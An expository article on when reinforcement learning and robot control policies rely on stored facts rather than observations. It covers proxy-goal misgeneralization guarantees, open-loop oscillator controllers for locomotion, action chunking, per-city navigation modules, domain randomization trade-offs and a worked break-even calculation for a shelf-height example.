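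Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated how much reward a policy can lose in deployment by pursuing the proxy. Let β be the share of deployment levels that are revealing, and let C be an amount of reward the policy can lose in each of them. If revealing levels are rare enough in training that ordinary training produces a policy that pursues the proxy, that policy can lose more than βC on average. With β at 0.95 and C at 0.9, the loss is more than 0.855 out of a possible 1. A policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret would lose at most 0.01.

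Their trained agents did not always meet this guarantee. In their version of keys and chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way collected too many keys unless about 10 percent of the levels were revealing. A regret-based method that edits its stored levels did even worse when it had to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. The revealing levels had so few chests that the agent rarely did well by luck, so the estimate was too low. Those levels then seemed to have little regret, and the method seldom used them.

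When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the same method worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested, down to 0.001 percent. This calculation is possible in a small grid but rarely in a realistic task.

The guarantee also holds only if the reward is correct in the revealing levels, and only for levels that the training program can produce. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during any training, and that it is hard to anticipate all those that will matter. For example, if the training program can't change the height of a robot's camera, none of its levels will penalize the robot for storing that height.

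## When a stored fact does no harm

A robot that has stored its camera's height works well as long as nobody moves the camera. In general, a stored fact does no harm if it stays true wherever the network is used. When the fact does change, the harm is small if someone notices in time or if acting on the old value has only minor consequences. For example, if a warehouse shelf sinks by a centimetre, a robot that still lifts a box to the old height drops it only a centimetre.

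Storing a fact can even help. A stored value has no measurement error, and it is available when something blocks the view. Driving networks, for instance, draw more accurate maps of streets they trained on, including parts that no camera can see.

### Walking to a fixed rhythm

Walking is repetitive, so a robot may be able to do it with movements that ignore its observations. To test this, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built controllers that swing each joint back and forth like a pendulum. The target position of joint i at time t is

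qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, bᵢ is the middle of the swing, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θᵢ grows at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can move forward faster than it pushes back. A search algorithm tunes these numbers using only the total reward from each run. The numbers then stay fixed, so a computer could work out every target position before the robot takes a step.

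The controller for Swimmer, a simulated chain with two joints, is especially simple. Both joints swing at 0.62 cycles per second, with the second a twentieth of a cycle behind the first. Even the controller for a four-legged robot has fewer than 25 adjustable numbers. On average, networks trained with SAC, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, have about 27,000 times as many as the oscillators. The oscillators still rely on a standard motor controller, which measures the joints and calculates the force needed to move them to their targets.

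The table compares average scores on five standard simulated tasks after a million training steps. DDPG is an older deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Oscillators | SAC | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 | 334 | 25 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 |

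The oscillators did about as well as PPO overall. However, PPO's score and margin of error are identical for Hopper and Walker2d, so one of those entries is probably a copying error. SAC beat the oscillators on every task except Swimmer, scoring 2 to 4.5 times as high. Tripling the oscillators' training budget narrowed these gaps but did not close them.

Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one sensor, or fixed its reading at zero or at a large value. SAC's scores fell quickly, while the oscillators, which don't use the sensor, were unaffected. When SAC trained with noise on that sensor, it learned to ignore the reading and still did well, so the ordinary SAC networks had come to depend on an observation they didn't need. Random pushes did lower the oscillators' scores.

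The last test used a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. In simulation, the robot walked at 0.81 metres per second with SAC and 0.55 with the oscillators. In reality, it walked at 0.04 with SAC and 0.36 with the oscillators. SAC's commands changed too rapidly for the real motors, whereas the oscillators' sine waves are smooth. SAC might have transferred better with randomized training or a penalty on jerky movements, so observing the joints may not have been the problem. Raffin and colleagues point out that an open-loop controller can't recover from a fall, and that a robot needs feedback to adapt to changing conditions.

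### When a recording is good enough

A fixed sequence of actions works best when small errors die out by themselves. Suppose a robot starts 10 centimetres off course. After ten steps, the error is about 3.5 centimetres if each step multiplies it by 0.9, and about 26 centimetres if each step multiplies it by 1.1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that when errors die out in this way, carrying out several actions between observations can prevent mistakes from compounding in a robot that learns by copying an expert.

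Sometimes an agent needs observations to discover a good sequence of actions but not to repeat it. In *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, Terpin and D'Andrea (2025) trained agents to rotate a cylinder in flowing water to reduce or increase its drag. They later replayed the agents' recorded actions without observations. They also trained agents that could measure the drag but not see the flow.

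| Control | Drag reduced by | Drag increased by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that observed the flow | 32.4% | 25.5% |
| Replay of its recorded actions | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Agent trained without observing the flow | 31.4% | 1.8% |

The recordings worked nearly as well as the agents that made them. But no agent learned to increase the drag without seeing the flow. One likely reason is that rotating the cylinder usually lowers the drag at first, even in runs that later raise it, so the early results of a good sequence look bad.

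Terpin and D'Andrea let the water settle for a minute before each run, so every replay began in similar conditions. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), a replay in a turbulent flow started from a different state and lost much of the benefit. A recording can also work for only part of a task. In *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent steers a droplet along an L-shaped path. When the researchers replayed its motor commands without the camera, the droplet followed the straight section closely but stopped at the corner.

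Many robot arms plan a series of movements and carry out several before taking a new observation. They go up to a second without one, which limits how long they can act on outdated information. Carrying out several movements at a time often raises success rates, but Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that it mainly compensates for a lack of memory. Most of these arms' control policies receive only the latest one or two images, so they have no record of, for example, how long the arm has already paused. In a simulated furniture task with 1,000 demonstrations, a policy that received two images did best with six movements at a time, succeeding in 90.6 percent of runs. Policies that received 12 to 20 images did best with fewer than four and reached 93.2 percent.

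### A separate module for each city

Some tasks require a network to store facts about its surroundings. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to travel through photographs from Google Street View. The agent sees part of the view from where it stands and is given a destination, described by how far that destination is from fixed landmarks. When the agent gets within 100 metres, it receives a new destination. It has no map, so it has to learn the street layout during training.

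The network has three parts. The first processes the image. The second, the city module, combines the result with the destination and passes 64 numbers to the third, which chooses whether to turn or move forward. Each city has its own module, but all cities share the other two parts. Only the city module receives the destination, so it has to learn where places are, while the shared parts can learn skills that are useful in any city.

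To test this division, Mirowski and colleagues trained an agent in four areas of Manhattan, froze the shared parts, and trained only a new module for a fifth area, around Wall Street. The agent did about as well there as one trained on all five areas together, and only slightly worse than one trained on Wall Street alone. Transfer worked better the more areas the agent had trained in. It also worked better when the third part received image information only through the city module, although this arrangement was worse for training in a single city.

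This design confines much of the stored information to a part that engineers can replace. If a city's streets changed, they could presumably retrain that city's module without changing the others, though Mirowski and colleagues did not test this. The system also needs the city's identity to use the right module.

The agent can't navigate a new city until its module has been trained, and even a trained module can have gaps. In one experiment, the agent could pass through certain areas during training but never received a destination in them. It later failed to reach 11 percent of destinations there when the areas were about 250 metres wide, and 38 percent when they were about a kilometre wide. Researchers can instead supply the local information as an observation. In *Learning To Follow Directions in Street View* (2019), agents receive written driving directions, so researchers could train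 them in New York and test them in Pittsburgh without first training a new module.

### The cost of making a network read

More varied training can teach a network to observe a fact, but it can also make learning harder. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the benefit with a small cross-shaped maze. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. In training, each of the four starting positions has its own background colour, so the agent can choose the right move from the colour alone. A PPO agent solved all four training mazes this way but failed when the background was white. If the agent also explores the other arms during training, it sees every colour in every position, and the colour no longer predicts the right move.

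The cost comes from how many agents learn. DQN, for example, adjusts its reward estimates towards a target:

target = immediate reward + γ · estimated value of the next move

Exploration takes the agent to places where it has rarely tried the moves it would normally choose, so its estimate for the next move may be poor, which would make the network's training target inaccurate. In a larger maze with four rooms, adding random moves to DQN's training data slightly improved its performance in new mazes but made its value estimates less accurate.

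Weltevrede and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each training run with a random number of exploratory steps, then discarding those steps and training the agent only on what it did afterwards. This gave more accurate estimates and better performance in new mazes than simply exploring more. But the discarded steps take time, and the PPO version did worse in its training mazes. The experiments also don't fully establish that inaccurate targets had limited the other agents. Exploration also can't vary something that stays the same throughout training, such as the location of the cheese in a maze.

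Training can randomize a constant, but too much randomization can make a robot overcautious. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomization for a walking robot. The typical error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle range and 0.27 with the wide one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) likewise found that a little randomization often helped in simulated control tasks, and that more could reduce the gains.

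Randomizing a simulation to prevent memorization can also reduce performance only slightly. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone learned to balance a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10 percent. It earned an average reward of 398 in training, compared with 428 for a drone whose properties never changed, a small gap relative to the variation between runs. In tests with varying properties, the drone trained with variation earned 643 and the other earned 440. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomization stayed upright about equally often in simulation, but those trained without it fell immediately on the real bicycle.

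Engineers can reduce the drawbacks of randomization by first measuring what they can, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends this for tasks that need precision.

### A break-even example

Whether reading is worth its cost depends on how often the fact will have changed. Suppose a robot that relies on a stored shelf height succeeds 98 percent of the time if the shelf hasn't moved and 10 percent if it has. A robot that reads the height succeeds 92 percent of the time in either case. If the shelf has moved in a fraction p of runs, the first robot's success rate is

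0.98(1 − p) + 0.10p = 0.98 − 0.88p

The two robots do equally well when 0.98 − 0.88p = 0.92, so p = 0.06/0.88, or about 6.8 percent. Below that, the robot that relies on memory does better.

Here p is the share of runs that take place after the shelf has moved, so a single unnoticed move can push p above the threshold. If the robots work 250 days a year and someone moves the shelf once, relying on memory is better for the year only if the move happens within about the last 17 days.

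The break-even point also depends on how much harm a failure does. If a failure after the shelf has moved does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, perhaps because the box falls on someone, weighting failures by harm in the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 0.7 percent.

If the robot can detect when the shelf moves, it can rely on a stored height even when movements are more frequent. Suppose a sensor detects 90 percent of movements without false alarms, and the robot reads the height whenever the sensor detects one. Its success rate after a movement becomes 0.9 · 0.92 + 0.1 · 0.10, or about 84 percent. Using the stored height the rest of the time then succeeds more often than always reading the height, as long as p, the probability that the shelf has moved, is below about 42 percent.

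### Facts that nobody knew were stored

This calculation requires an estimate of how likely each stored fact is to change, but designers often don't know which facts their system has stored. They can find some of them by listing the features that stay fixed throughout the training set, then varying each one and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In a simulator, many of these features, such as the camera's height, the objects' masses and the length of each run, are settings that a program can list.

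A similar check can find possible lookups by identifying pairs of features that always go together, such as wall colour and shelf height. This takes more work, since 50 features form 1,225 pairs, and a lookup can depend on more than two features.

The list will also leave out features that nobody thought to record, including the robot's condition. In *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026), researchers replayed a recorded walk on a small humanoid robot and found that it worked substantially worse than it had during their original data collection, perhaps because parts had worn. A controller that used feedback to adjust the same walk raised the success rate from 62 to 78 percent in an office and from 30 to 42.5 percent in a laboratory. Feedback can therefore compensate for some changes that designers have not identified.
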